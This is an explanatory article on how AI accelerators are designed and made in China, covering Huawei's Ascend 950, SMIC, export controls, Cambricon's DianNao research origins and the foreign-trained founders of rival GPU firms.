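# China's AI chip expertise: professors, chip designers and chip manufacturers

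## How AI chips are made and who holds the know-how in China

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most capable accelerators and the machines for making them. China set out to build its own chip industry well before then, and Chinese companies now sell their own accelerators, most notably Huawei's Ascend series.

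Making such a chip takes several kinds of expertise, held by different people. University researchers know much more about how to organise a chip than about how to mass-produce it. TrendForce's market research report *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes a gap between what Chinese firms can design and what Chinese factories can make.

Huawei's Ascend 950 is useful to follow because it draws on nearly every part of China's chip industry. Tom's Hardware reported that Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, announced it on 18 September 2025, with successors planned for 2027 and 2028.

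### Architecture and circuit design

Making an AI chip starts with its architecture. Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Multiplying two 16-by-16 matrices takes 4,096 multiplications. An ordinary processor core does a few at a time, while an accelerator can have a block of circuits that does them all at once. The architect decides how many of these blocks the chip gets, how much memory sits beside them and how data moves between them.

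Academics are strongest at this step, since they can test an architecture in simulation without owning a factory. Cambricon, an AI chip company in Beijing, grew out of a state research institute. Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University, heads a newer start-up, Dongfang Suanxin, which is trying to get round US controls by stacking chips vertically (Cao, 2026, *Chinese AI chip start-up bets on 3D stacking to bypass US controls*).

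Circuit designers then turn the architecture into a layout of billions of transistors. They describe the chip's behaviour in a programming language for hardware and simulate it. Electronic design automation (EDA) software translates the description into logic gates, places the gates and routes the wires between them. The designers check whether signals arrive on time and how much power the chip will draw, and usually have to revise the design. HiSilicon, Huawei's design subsidiary, does this work for Ascend. Cambricon, Moore Threads, Biren and MetaX are fabless companies, meaning they design chips and pay another firm to manufacture them. The engineers with this know-how have taken a chip through the whole process, some of them at Nvidia or its American rival AMD.

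Chinese chip designers still rely on American electronic design automation (EDA) software. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, told EDA suppliers that they needed licences to sell to China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms. Also in July, the EDA company Cadence pleaded guilty to illegally selling its tools between 2015 and 2021 to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university that has developed Chinese supercomputers.

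### Tape-out and fabrication

At tape-out, the designers send the finished layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips that other firms design. The foundry turns the layout into photomasks, which carry the pattern for each layer of the chip, and the first samples come back months later. If the simulations missed an error, the designers may need new masks and have to wait again. The layout must also follow the rules of one foundry's process, so a designer who changes foundry must redo much of the work.

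That matters because Chinese designers have had to change foundries. The Congressional Research Service notes that Huawei used other design firms as go-betweens to get TSMC to make its Ascend chips despite US rules. In 2023 BIS tightened its controls on Chinese design firms, which observers read as an attempt to stop them sending advanced designs to foundries abroad. The main domestic alternative is SMIC, China's largest foundry.

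A foundry builds the circuit in layers on a silicon wafer. Machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive material, project the mask's pattern onto it and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. The cycle repeats, for hundreds of steps in all. SMIC prints its patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light because extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print finer patterns, cannot be exported to China. Its best-documented advanced process belongs to the 7-nanometre generation. TSMC had a 7-nanometre process in 2018, and MERICS, a German think tank on China, infers a lag of roughly five years from this in its profile *Semiconductors*.

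The Ascend 950's own dimensions show how a factory's limits reach back into design. The previous Ascend 910C had two logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) of about 665 square millimetres each. The 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, thinks the likely reason is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work: many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, and the 950 will depend much more on SMIC. If fatal defects fall at random over the wafer, the expected yield is

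$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

where *A* is the area of a die and *D* the number of defects per unit of area. Take 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen only for illustration. A 665 mm² die then yields 26 per cent and a 400 mm² die 45 per cent, so the smaller die gives about 70 per cent more working silicon from the same wafer. Huawei's designers can choose the area. Only SMIC's process engineers can bring down *D*.

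China's chip manufacturers use largely foreign machines. SMIC has come under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs by pushing its existing foreign equipment to the limit, according to American Affairs, a policy journal. Chinese toolmakers are stronger in some steps than in others. Naura and AMEC sell machines for etching and depositing films, and HuaHai Qingke sells machines that polish wafers flat. In *Challenges and opportunities for semiconductor equipment facing 15th Five-Year Plan*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua and several industry alliances, urge toolmakers to stop copying foreign machines one by one and look for different technical routes. But a toolmaker still needs a working factory to test its machines in, and it learns most from the engineers who run them.

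### Memory and packaging

AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply data fast enough to keep the logic die busy. HBM consists of stacked memory chips with thousands of vertical connections running through them. Huawei's two versions of the 950 share the same compute die but have different memory. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes and moves 1.6 terabytes per second. The 950DT, due at the end of 2026, has 144 gigabytes and moves 4 terabytes per second. Reading the whole memory once takes 80 milliseconds on the 950PR and 36 on the 950DT. A large language model has to read its stored parameters repeatedly as it generates text, so memory bandwidth directly affects its speed.

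HBM is the step where China has the least know-how. CXMT, a company in Hefei, is the obvious candidate to make it. MERICS ranks CXMT as the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM (ordinary working memory) by capacity, but it mostly makes older products. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume production by late November 2026. Huawei nevertheless ships accelerators with what it calls its own HBM, and has not named the source. Its engineers can certainly design HBM, and they have a paper on one design in the draft programme for the February 2027 meeting of ISSCC, the main conference on chip circuits, according to *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026) on the Japanese technology blog すまほん!!. It remains unclear who can manufacture it in quantity, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected HBM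 to become the bottleneck on Huawei's output.

Packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks into one component. The dies in such a package are often called chiplets, small chips that together act as a larger one. China has long been a leader in ordinary packaging and testing, and companies such as JCET have decades of experience. Advanced packaging is harder because the connections between dies are so fine that the work resembles chipmaking. Chinese companies are investing in it. SJ Semiconductor has started building a 10-billion-yuan plant in Shanghai for stacked chips (Li, 2026, *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project*), and JCET is investing $1.15 billion in another plant (Shen, 2026, *China’s JCET to build new plant in Shanghai*).

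Advanced packaging resembles chipmaking, so Chinese toolmakers can adapt machines they already know how to build. According to AsiaAI.FYI's *China's Advanced Packaging Push* (2026), a digest of a Korean press report, Naura is working on tools that bond dies face to face, and AMEC is working on tools that cut wafers with plasma. Much of this equipment is still in early trials.

### Software

The finished accelerator needs software that translates a developer's model into instructions for that particular chip. The software consists of a compiler and a library of hand-tuned routines, one for each common operation. A slow routine can waste most of the chip's computing power. Programmers hold the expertise at this last step, and it grows as more people use the chip. Nvidia's software, CUDA, has had nearly twenty years of use and correction by outside programmers. Huawei's equivalent is called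 CANN. Huawei wants Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026), and that takes work from model developers as well as from Huawei. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek prepared its V4 model for Ascend in early 2026, its engineers reportedly rewrote more than 200 routines.

### Tacit knowledge

Process engineers in particular rely on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. When TSMC built its first factory in Arizona, for example, it owned the process, had all the documents and could buy the same machines it used in Taiwan. But in July 2023 it postponed production from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers with experience installing equipment in a chip plant, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to train local workers.

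DevelopSense's *Tacit Knowledge Transfer Makes the News*, a blog post on John Naughton's Guardian article about such moves, says that documents alone are a poor way to pass on know-how, and that newcomers learn by being in the same room as experienced staff and watching how they solve problems. The article also cites an older case, according to patrick's *Tacit knowledge*, a post for the InSECT research project. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser, the TEA laser. None of them managed it from published papers alone, and the ones that succeeded had contact with somebody who had already built one.

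A research paper usually reports one device or one step that worked on a small number of samples, whereas a chip factory has to make every step work on every wafer. If a process has 500 steps and each ruins one chip in a thousand, about 61 per cent of the chips survive. If each step ruins one in ten thousand, 95 per cent do. Engineers make that improvement by measuring thousands of wafers, tracing faults to particular machines and adjusting them, which they can only do while the line is running. Little of what they learn is published in journals, because it would be a trade secret and because the right settings for one machine may be slightly wrong for the next.

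Experienced people are therefore valuable, and Chinese foundries have trouble keeping them. At a trade fair in March 2026, Lee Haiming, a senior vice-president at the state-owned foundry Chongqing Xinlian, called talent retention a key constraint and said China was five to ten years behind in chips for cars and data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese chip industry leaders admit the country lags five to ten years*). Lee's company specialises in chips for cars, so the estimate is an informed impression of AI chips rather than a measurement.

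### From the first courses to the 2026–30 plan

Semiconductor teaching in China began at five universities in 1956, when the government made the field a priority in its long-term science plan. For decades afterwards, state laboratories did the research and separate state factories did the manufacturing, and the two exchanged little. By 1985 China had imported 24 second-hand production lines, but only one factory, in Wuxi, met its production targets.

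In 2014 the government set a goal of reaching a world-leading level in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, and created the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", to help pay for it. The fund raises money from state investors, including the Ministry of Finance, China Development Bank and the state tobacco company, and buys stakes in chip firms, including SMIC. A second round in 2019 raised about 200 billion yuan and invested in factories' suppliers as well as factories. A third round in 2024 raised about 340 billion yuan. MERICS puts the total at more than 686 billion yuan (€87.5 billion), not counting local government support or private investment. This money buys machines and gives engineers a production line to learn on, but it cannot shorten the learning by much.

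In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for breaking a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay a further $1 billion and replace its management, but Chinese companies had seen how quickly losing American parts could stop a large firm.

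The department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. The list names foreign companies, institutes and people, and under US export rules nobody may send them specified items without a licence. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) explain that BIS usually presumes it will refuse the licence. A listing does not automatically cover legally separate subsidiaries, and a rule that would widen its coverage is on hold until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

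Huawei could still order chips from TSMC, so in 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to cover chips made for Huawei. The rule gives the United States control over certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so TSMC could no longer make Huawei's chips without a US licence.

The October 2022 controls applied to China as a whole, not just to individual companies. *Balancing the Ledger*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how they covered high-end chips, manufacturing equipment and know-how. One provision requires US citizens and residents to have a licence before they support advanced chipmaking in China. The controls also put into practice an idea from AI policy called compute governance, which means overseeing AI by tracking or limiting the computing hardware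 used to train and run it. A recent example is the rule BIS (2026) issued in November against remotely using data centres in third countries to get round the chip restrictions.

China's legislature approved the current five-year plan, for 2026–30, on 12 March 2026. The plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, in the translation by Bruegel, a Brussels think tank. It also calls for better advanced manufacturing, faster work on equipment, materials and components, and an exceptional expansion of university courses in AI and integrated circuits, according to the extracts in China Electronics News' *十五五”规划纲要中的半导体蓝图* (2026).

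A separate plan for electronics manufacturing followed in September. It sets targets of 30 trillion yuan in revenue by 2030 for the larger firms in the sector and 3.5 per cent for research spending, according to Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development plan for electronic information manufacturing sector* (2026). Both figures also cover consumer electronics, so the plan's order of priorities is a better guide to its relevance for AI chips. "Full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" come first among the measures for strengthening the industry's foundations, according to Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). The chain runs from design and EDA tools through manufacturing, equipment and materials to packaging. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the largest gaps are in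 advanced manufacturing, and that in many other segments Chinese alternatives exist but perform less well. *Review and Prospect of the Development of China's New-Generation Information Technology Industry* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), published in a Chinese engineering journal, lists similar weaknesses: too few home-made core components, lagging advanced processes and dependence on foreign high-end software.

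## Cambricon: a state research institute's papers become a chip company

The founders of the Beijing chip designer Cambricon were researchers at the Institute of Computing Technology (ICT), part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS). They published a series of accelerator designs in 2014 and 2015 and started the company in March 2016. Cambricon lost money every year from 2017 to 2024 and made its first annual profit in 2025.

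### The researchers

Chen Yunji and Chen Tianshi are brothers from Jiangxi province who entered university at 14 and 16, according to South China Morning Post's *The brothers behind Cambricon, the chip start-up powering China’s AI ambitions* (2019). Chen Yunji came to ICT as a doctoral student in 2002. He spent more than ten years on Loongson, a project to develop a Chinese general-purpose processor, and became a chief architect of its Godson-3 chip, according to his ICT staff page, *Yunji Chen*. The Loongson team presented 65- and 32-nanometre versions of the chip at ISSCC in 2011 and 2013, so he knew something about taking a design from simulation to manufacturing.

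Chen Tianshi's early work was more theoretical. The pre-2012 publications he lists in *Tianshi Chen* are mostly about evolutionary algorithms (search methods modelled on natural selection) and ways of checking processors for errors.

The third main figure was Olivier Temam of Inria, France's national computer science institute. According to ICT's *A Brief Introduction to The DianNao Project*, Temam argued in a 2010 keynote at ISCA, a leading computer architecture conference, that chip designers should turn to machine-learning accelerators. In 2012 he published a first design, which was small and fast but could not get data from memory quickly enough. He and Chen Yunji began working on the next design in a joint laboratory of Inria and ICT. They called it DianNao, Mandarin for "computer" (literally "electric brain").

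*DianNao* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2014) presented the design in March 2014 and won the conference's best paper award. Six of the seven authors worked at ICT, but the project was fairly international. Chinese state programmes, French research grants, Intel and a Google Faculty Research Award funded it. The team laid out the chip with software from Synopsys, an American company, using TSMC's library of circuit parts for its 65-nanometre process.

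### How DianNao works

DianNao runs neural networks that somebody has already trained. A network consists of layers, and in the simplest kind of layer every output depends on every input:

$$y_n = f\left(\sum_i w_{n,i}\,x_i\right)$$

The $x_i$ are the inputs, the $w_{n,i}$ are weights that the network learned in training, and $f$ is a simple function, such as one that maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

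DianNao has circuits for only 16 outputs and reuses them, because the most obvious design, with a separate circuit for every output and every weight, would take up too much space for large layers. When the team laid out that design, a layer with 16 inputs and 16 outputs took up about 0.7 square millimetres, and one with 32 of each took 2.66. The area grows with the square of the layer's width, so a layer with thousands of outputs would need hundreds or thousands of square millimetres.

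In each clock cycle, the chip takes in 16 inputs and 256 weights, one for each pairing of an input with an output. An array of 256 multipliers calculates the products at once. Sixteen trees of adders, one for each output, then sum the products. Small registers hold the running totals while the chip works through the rest of the inputs. When a total is complete, a last stage applies the curve $f$, approximated by 16 straight line segments.

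The multipliers use 16-bit fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. Each takes up about a sixth of the area of a 32-bit floating-point multiplier. The lower precision raised the error rate only slightly on a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, from 3.11 to 3.37 per cent.

Three buffers, small memories on the chip itself, surround this array. One holds inputs, one holds weights and one holds outputs, including unfinished totals. An ordinary processor would keep all three in one cache, but this chip needs 32 bytes of inputs and 512 bytes of weights each cycle. A cache with rows wide enough for the weights would waste energy each time the chip read a few inputs, while one with narrow rows would need many reads to collect the weights. New weights might also push out inputs that the chip still needed. With separate buffers, the designers could give each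 one rows of the right width, and the chip can fetch the next batch of data while it calculates.

The buffers are tiny, however. The one for weights holds 32 kilobytes, while a large layer has megabytes of weights, so most weights have to come from main memory outside the chip. The multipliers can use about 500 gigabytes of weights per second (512 bytes per cycle at 0.98 billion cycles per second), but the main memory in the team's simulation supplied at most 250. Chen and colleagues designed the chip around memory, which many earlier designers had left out of their measurements because they concentrated on the arithmetic.

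### Data reuse in one layer

One of the team's examples is a layer with 8,192 inputs and 256 outputs. It has 8,192 × 256 = 2,097,152 weights. A simple program calculates one output at a time and fetches all the inputs again for each. If $N_i$ is the number of inputs and $N_n$ the number of outputs, the numbers that travel to and from memory are

$$N_i N_n + N_i N_n + N_n = 4{,}194{,}560$$

for inputs, weights and outputs in that order. At two bytes each, that is 8.4 megabytes.

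DianNao splits the inputs into eight chunks of 1,024, which is as many as its input buffer holds. It loads a chunk once and uses it for all 256 outputs, 16 at a time, before loading the next. The unfinished totals wait in the output buffer. Each input now travels only once:

$$N_i + N_i N_n + N_n = 2{,}105{,}600$$

That is 4.2 megabytes, half as much as before. *DianNao Family*, a later overview by Chen, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), also reports a reduction of about 50 per cent for this type of layer.

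The input traffic has fallen by a factor of 256, but weights make up 99.6 per cent of the remaining traffic. Reordering the work cannot reduce the weight traffic, because each weight belongs to a single pair of input and output. The multipliers need 8,192 cycles, or 8.4 microseconds, for the layer, while fetching 4.2 megabytes at 250 gigabytes per second takes 17 microseconds. Even with the reuse, the arithmetic circuits would be idle about half the time.

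Convolutional layers, which were common in image recognition, suit the design much better. They usually apply the same small filter at every position in an image, so the chip can load a weight once and use it many times.

### Speed, area and power

The finished layout measured 3.02 square millimetres, less than a hundredth the area of one Ascend 950 die, and drew 485 milliwatts, not counting main memory. Chen and colleagues give its speed as 452 billion operations per second, but their figures of 496 operations per cycle and 0.98 billion cycles per second multiply to 486 billion, so one of the numbers is slightly off.

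On ten large layers from recent networks, DianNao was on average 118 times as fast as a simulated general-purpose core and used 21 times less energy, this time including main memory. The core ran at 2 gigahertz and could do eight 16-bit operations at once. It was a rather weak baseline, averaging only about two operations per cycle, partly because it had no prefetcher, a circuit that loads data before the program needs it. On three of the layers, DianNao was on average 630 times as fast, but the team expected a prefetcher to cancel the extra advantage there. On one layer with few inputs, DianNao was only about twice as fast.

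The energy results support the team's main argument better than the speed results do. When the researchers set the energy used by main memory to zero for both chips, DianNao's advantage grew more than tenfold. Its arithmetic already used so little energy that further savings had to come from moving less data.

### DaDianNao and the instruction set

DaDianNao ("big computer"), published later in 2014, keeps all the weights on the chip. It stores them in embedded DRAM, which holds nearly three times as much data in the same area as the usual on-chip memory. Each chip has 16 tiles, each with its own multipliers next to 2 megabytes of weights. Another 4 megabytes in the middle of the chip hold inputs and outputs, for a total of 36 megabytes.

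For a bigger network, the designers connect several chips. The chips exchange only inputs and outputs, which are far fewer than the weights. Sixty-four chips can hold about a billion 16-bit weights, as many as the largest networks of the time had. In the earlier example, the 2.1 million weights would already be on the chip, and its 16 tiles could process them in 512 cycles, less than a microsecond.

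DaDianNao is a much larger chip, at 68 square millimetres in a 28-nanometre process. In simulation, one chip was 21 times as fast as Nvidia's K20M, a GPU made with the same generation of technology, and used 331 times less energy. A system of 64 chips was 451 times as fast as the GPU but only 21 times as fast as a single DaDianNao chip, so much of the added computing power went to waste.

Two more designs followed in 2015. ShiDianNao connects directly to a camera sensor and runs small image networks without main memory. PuDianNao handles seven machine-learning methods, including some that do not use neural networks.

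Software was the weak point of the first DianNao. The team had written three code generators, one for each type of layer, and thought a compiler "would be overkill". But machine-learning researchers keep inventing new types of layer. Chen Yunji's group at ICT responded with Cambricon, an instruction set published in 2016. An instruction set is the list of basic operations that software can tell a processor to perform. Cambricon's operations work on single numbers, vectors and matrices, and programmers can combine them into layers that the chip's designers did not anticipate. According to ICT, the Cambricon paper received the highest score from that year's ISCA reviewers.

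### Huawei as customer and competitor

The company kept the name of the researchers' CAS project, Cambricon, which they had named after the Cambrian explosion (a burst of new animal life about 540 million years ago). Its four founders included the brothers and Liu Shaoli, the instruction set paper's lead author. Chen Tianshi became chief executive. Chen Yunji soon went back to research and is now deputy director of ICT and head of the State Key Lab of Processors, according to his column in China Daily.

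At first Cambricon licensed designs to other chipmakers. Huawei built Cambricon's processor into its 2017 phone chip, the Kirin 970, to handle AI tasks. Licensing suited a young company with a research background because the customer handled the rest of the chip and had it manufactured. Investors valued Cambricon at $2.5 billion in June 2018. By 2019, CAS was saying that nearly 100 million phones and servers contained the company's technology, the South China Morning Post reported.

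But in 2018 Huawei decided to use a design from its own subsidiary, HiSilicon, and the contract ended. This badly hurt Cambricon's revenue. The company now had to sell complete accelerators under its own name, and Huawei was soon selling accelerators too.

Cambricon listed on the Shanghai stock exchange's STAR Market in July 2020. It raised $369 million, and its share price more than tripled on the first day. The US government added it to the Entity List in December 2022. After that, Cambricon struggled to access advanced manufacturing processes, and its products became less competitive. In 2023 it relied heavily on customers with government ties and laid off half the staff of its car-chip unit. Several early investors, including Alibaba, sold their shares. In 2024 it still lost 457 million yuan on revenue of 1.18 billion yuan.

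### Profit and a large stockpile

Cambricon made its first quarterly profit in the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese companies were under growing government pressure to replace Nvidia's chips. In the first nine months of 2026, it had revenue of 9.53 billion yuan, about twice that of a year earlier, and a net profit of 3.71 billion yuan, according to its unaudited third-quarter report, *2026年第三季度报告* (2026). Government subsidies contributed 123 million yuan, so the company would still be very profitable without them. Third-quarter revenue was 3.53 billion yuan ($530 million), a record according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026).

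Cambricon is still a fairly small supplier. It had 5 per cent of China's market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026, against Huawei's 28 per cent, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026).

Cambricon's inventory grew from 4.9 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than its revenue for those nine months. It had also paid suppliers 3 billion yuan in advance, and its unpaid bills and promissory notes to suppliers had risen from 1.1 billion yuan to 6.8 billion.

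China Securities Journal's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) interprets these figures as a large-scale effort to lock in manufacturing capacity and stock up for deliveries. That strategy makes sense for a company that has lost access to suppliers before, but it is risky because accelerators lose value when better ones come out, and Cambricon's customers had paid only 141 million yuan in advance.

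Zheng (2026) reports in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* that Cambricon has set a revenue target of at least 100 billion yuan for 2026 to 2028. To reach it, the company would need to average about 10 billion yuan in each of the nine remaining quarters, nearly three times its quarterly record. Investors seem to have doubts. By 23 October the share price had fallen 37 per cent from its late June peak, though the company was still worth 586 billion yuan.

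### Did DianNao influence Google, Nvidia and Huawei?

In an account published in 2026, Chen Yunji writes that ICT began fundamental research on deep-learning processors in 2008, when few people were interested, and later developed the world's first such chip. He says the work came before Google's TPU (its in-house accelerator), Nvidia's Tensor Core (the part of its GPUs that multiplies matrices) and Huawei's NPU (the AI block in its phone chips). He adds that nearly 2,000 institutions in 80 countries have cited or adopted the ICT work. ICT's biography of Chen Yunji lists Google among the institutions that follow his papers in their own research on such processors.

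Chen Yunji is right about the order of publication. The DianNao paper came out in March 2014. Google began using the TPU in its data centres in 2015 and published a detailed description in 2017. Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores and Huawei released the Kirin 970 that same year.

The claim to the first chip is weaker. Nobody manufactured any of the four DianNao designs, according to Google's engineers, and Google had working TPUs before Cambricon existed as a company. CAS has used the narrower phrase "first commercial deep learning processor", which is easier to defend because Google built the TPU for its own use.

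Neural network chips are also much older than either project. Intel had one in the early 1990s, and in 2011 a group that included the AI researcher Yann LeCun published NeuFlow, an accelerator for convolutional networks. The DianNao paper discusses both. As for the starting date of 2008, the earliest paper on neural network hardware in either brother's list of selected publications is from 2012, and Temam co-authored it. The brothers may have worked on the subject for years without publishing.

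Showing that DianNao influenced the TPU is harder. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) explain in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that Google decided to build the chip in 2013, after its engineers calculated that the company would need twice as many data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google designed, built and installed the TPU in 15 months, so it had probably started before the DianNao paper appeared.

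Both designs use low-precision arithmetic and on-chip memory that software manages directly. But the TPU's main component is a systolic array, a grid of 65,536 multipliers that pass data from neighbour to neighbour, and Jouppi and colleagues trace this idea to the early 1980s. They describe DianNao only as related work and say its array has 64 multipliers, when it has 256, so they may not have studied it very closely. They also found that memory bandwidth limited four of their six main applications, and two teams with the same problem could easily have arrived at similar designs.

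The best evidence of a connection between DianNao and Google's TPU is Google's research award, which shows that somebody at Google knew about the DianNao project early enough to help pay for it. It is unclear whether the TPU's designers also knew about it.

The case for Nvidia depends mostly on the dates. Chen Yunji's references include two Nvidia patents on low-precision arithmetic, but patents are poor evidence of where an idea came from. Even when a patent cites an academic paper, a lawyer or examiner may have added the citation after the engineers finished.

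Huawei's first NPU was Cambricon's design. HiSilicon's engineers had to fit it into their phone chip and get software to run on it, and they would have learned a lot about it by doing so. They presented their own architecture, DaVinci, in 2019. Nobody outside Huawei can say how much of DaVinci came from Cambricon, but HiSilicon's engineers had a better opportunity to learn from Cambricon's design than anybody who only read the papers.

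### What the institute gave and what the company had to learn

ICT's most valuable contribution to Cambricon was the researchers who started it. They had worked on the same problem together for years, and one had helped design processors that reached production. They also stayed in touch with the institute, and Chen Tianshi was still publishing with ICT researchers in 2022. Their joint papers cover training, compilers and neural networks in which many of the weights are zero. Chen Yunji has applied for more than 100 patents, according to ICT's biography of him, but it is hard to know how many matter to Cambricon's products.

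The institute also kept a share of the company. Its asset management firm, Beijing Zhongke Suanyuan, holds 15.56 per cent, which was worth about 91 billion yuan ($14 billion) on 23 October 2026. CAS had set aside 10 million yuan for the original project. Chen Tianshi is the largest shareholder, with 28.32 per cent in his own name.

The papers end with a layout and a simulation, so they helped much less with manufacturing. After the Entity List cut its options, Cambricon also had to keep finding manufacturing capacity, and architecture research could not have prepared it for that.

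Cambricon also had to learn about its market. In 2014 the DianNao team chose not to support training because they thought few people would buy a chip for it. Training large models later became one of the main reasons to buy accelerators.

Google took a long time to learn to write software for its TPU chip, even though it designed the chip and wrote the applications that ran on it. Six programs made up 95 per cent of the TPU's work, and Google's engineers could ask their colleagues how quickly each one had to respond. They still needed 18 months after the first TPUs went into service to finish a better way of allocating the chip's memory, which reduced the memory the largest program needed from 24 megabytes to 14. Cambricon's engineers have to support models that other companies write and keep changing, and most of those companies are used to Nvidia's software.

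## Moore Threads, Biren and MetaX: designers who learned at foreign chip firms

Moore Threads, Biren, MetaX and Enflame are four of Cambricon's best-known rivals, and the Chinese press calls them the "four little dragons" of GPUs. Their chief architects mostly learned to design chips at American companies, while Cambricon's founders learned at a state institute. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip first made to draw images for computer games, but its many small arithmetic units later turned out to suit neural networks. All four companies started between 2018 and 2020 and had gone public by September 2026.

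### Where the founders worked

Two of Biren Technology's senior executives previously worked at American chip companies, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Hong Zhou, the chief technology officer, has worked on GPUs for nearly 30 years. He was engineering director at S3, an early American graphics chip company, and then spent a year and a half at Nvidia as a principal architect. He later ran hardware architecture at S3 Graphics for nine years and was chief architect at Futurewei, Huawei's research centre in the United States. Zhang Linglan, the chief operating officer, spent 14 years at AMD, where he was a GPU architect. He then worked for Samsung's American research centre and for the Austin laboratory of Hygon, a Chinese company that makes processors under a licence from AMD.

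Biren's founder, Zhang Wen, has a law degree from Harvard. He ran an LED chip company and an investment fund, and was president of the AI company SenseTime, before he started Biren in September 2019. He hired Hong and Zhang Linglan within about four months. Another co-founder, Jiao Guofang, had worked at Qualcomm and Huawei, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

Zhang Jianzhong, who founded Moore Threads in 2020, had been general manager of Nvidia's Chinese business, according to Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO* (2025). He had joined Nvidia in 2005 after management jobs at Hewlett-Packard and Dell, so he knew more about customers than about chip design. His co-founder Zhang Yubo, a former Nvidia GPU architect, took charge of the technology.

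All three of MetaX's founders came from AMD's Shanghai office. Huajin Securities' *沐曦股份（688802.SH）新股覆盖研究* (2025), a broker's note on the company's share offering, describes Chen Weiliang as a former senior director there and Peng Li and Yang Jian as former corporate fellows, a high technical rank. Enflame's founders, Zhao Lidong and Zhang Yalin, had also worked for AMD. Much of this training therefore took place in China, at offices American companies had opened to hire Chinese engineers.

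### The skills that moved

Job titles are only a rough guide to what people know, but these careers cover most of the expertise a GPU company needs. An architect decides how much memory each group of arithmetic units gets and how many tasks the chip can keep in progress at once. Textbooks explain these choices, but someone who has worked on several generations of GPUs also knows which ones slowed down real programs.

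Verification engineers check the design before tape-out. They typically write a second model of the chip in software, run huge numbers of test programs on both versions and look for differences. The job is harder for a GPU than for a chip like DianNao, which only had to run a few types of neural network layer. A GPU must also run programs that nobody has written yet. Engineers cannot test everything, so it helps to remember where earlier designs had bugs.

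A GPU company also needs compiler engineers and customer support. When a model runs slowly, the buyer may not know whether the problem is in the chip, the compiler or the model itself. Nvidia's staff in China had years of practice diagnosing such problems.

Moore Threads announced its first graphics cards in March 2022, and Biren presented its first large chip that August, less than three years after it was founded. A team with no experience would have struggled to work that quickly. But experience at a foreign firm can also be out of date. Hong left Nvidia in 2004, three years before the company released CUDA, the software that now makes its chips so hard to replace.

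### CUDA

A GPU program contains small routines called kernels, and thousands of threads run the same kernel at once on different data. CUDA lets programmers write kernels in a version of C++. Most AI developers describe a model in PyTorch, a widely used programming framework that calls ready-made kernels from Nvidia's libraries, and never write kernels themselves.

A rival can write a PyTorch back end that calls its own kernels instead, so models made only of standard operations need few changes. But developers who want more speed often add their own CUDA kernels, which have to be rewritten for the rival's chips.

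Moore Threads' MUSIFY tool converts CUDA code into code for the company's own system, MUSA. AMD offers a similar tool for its GPUs. According to the stock-information site 10jqka, MUSIFY has adapted more than a thousand CUDA applications, but the site's company profile reads like an advertisement and does not report how fast the converted programs run.

Converted code can also produce wrong answers. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and many programmers write that number into their kernels. Suppose each thread in a group holds one number and the program needs the total. In the first step, 16 threads each add a number from one of the other 16. Eight of those threads then add the results from the other eight, and so on, until one thread has the total after five steps. AMD's data-centre GPUs run threads in groups of 64. On those, the same five steps leave a separate total for each half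 of the group, and a program that reads only the first gets the wrong total without an error message.

A chip designer can avoid this problem by copying Nvidia's group size. To make old kernels run fast as well, the designer would have to copy more of Nvidia's choices, such as how much fast memory each group of threads can use. Close imitation saves customers work but leaves architects less room to improve the chip. The designer also has to keep up with Nvidia, which adds functions to CUDA with every new generation. Enflame, like Cambricon and Huawei, chose its own architecture and has to persuade customers to accept the extra software work.

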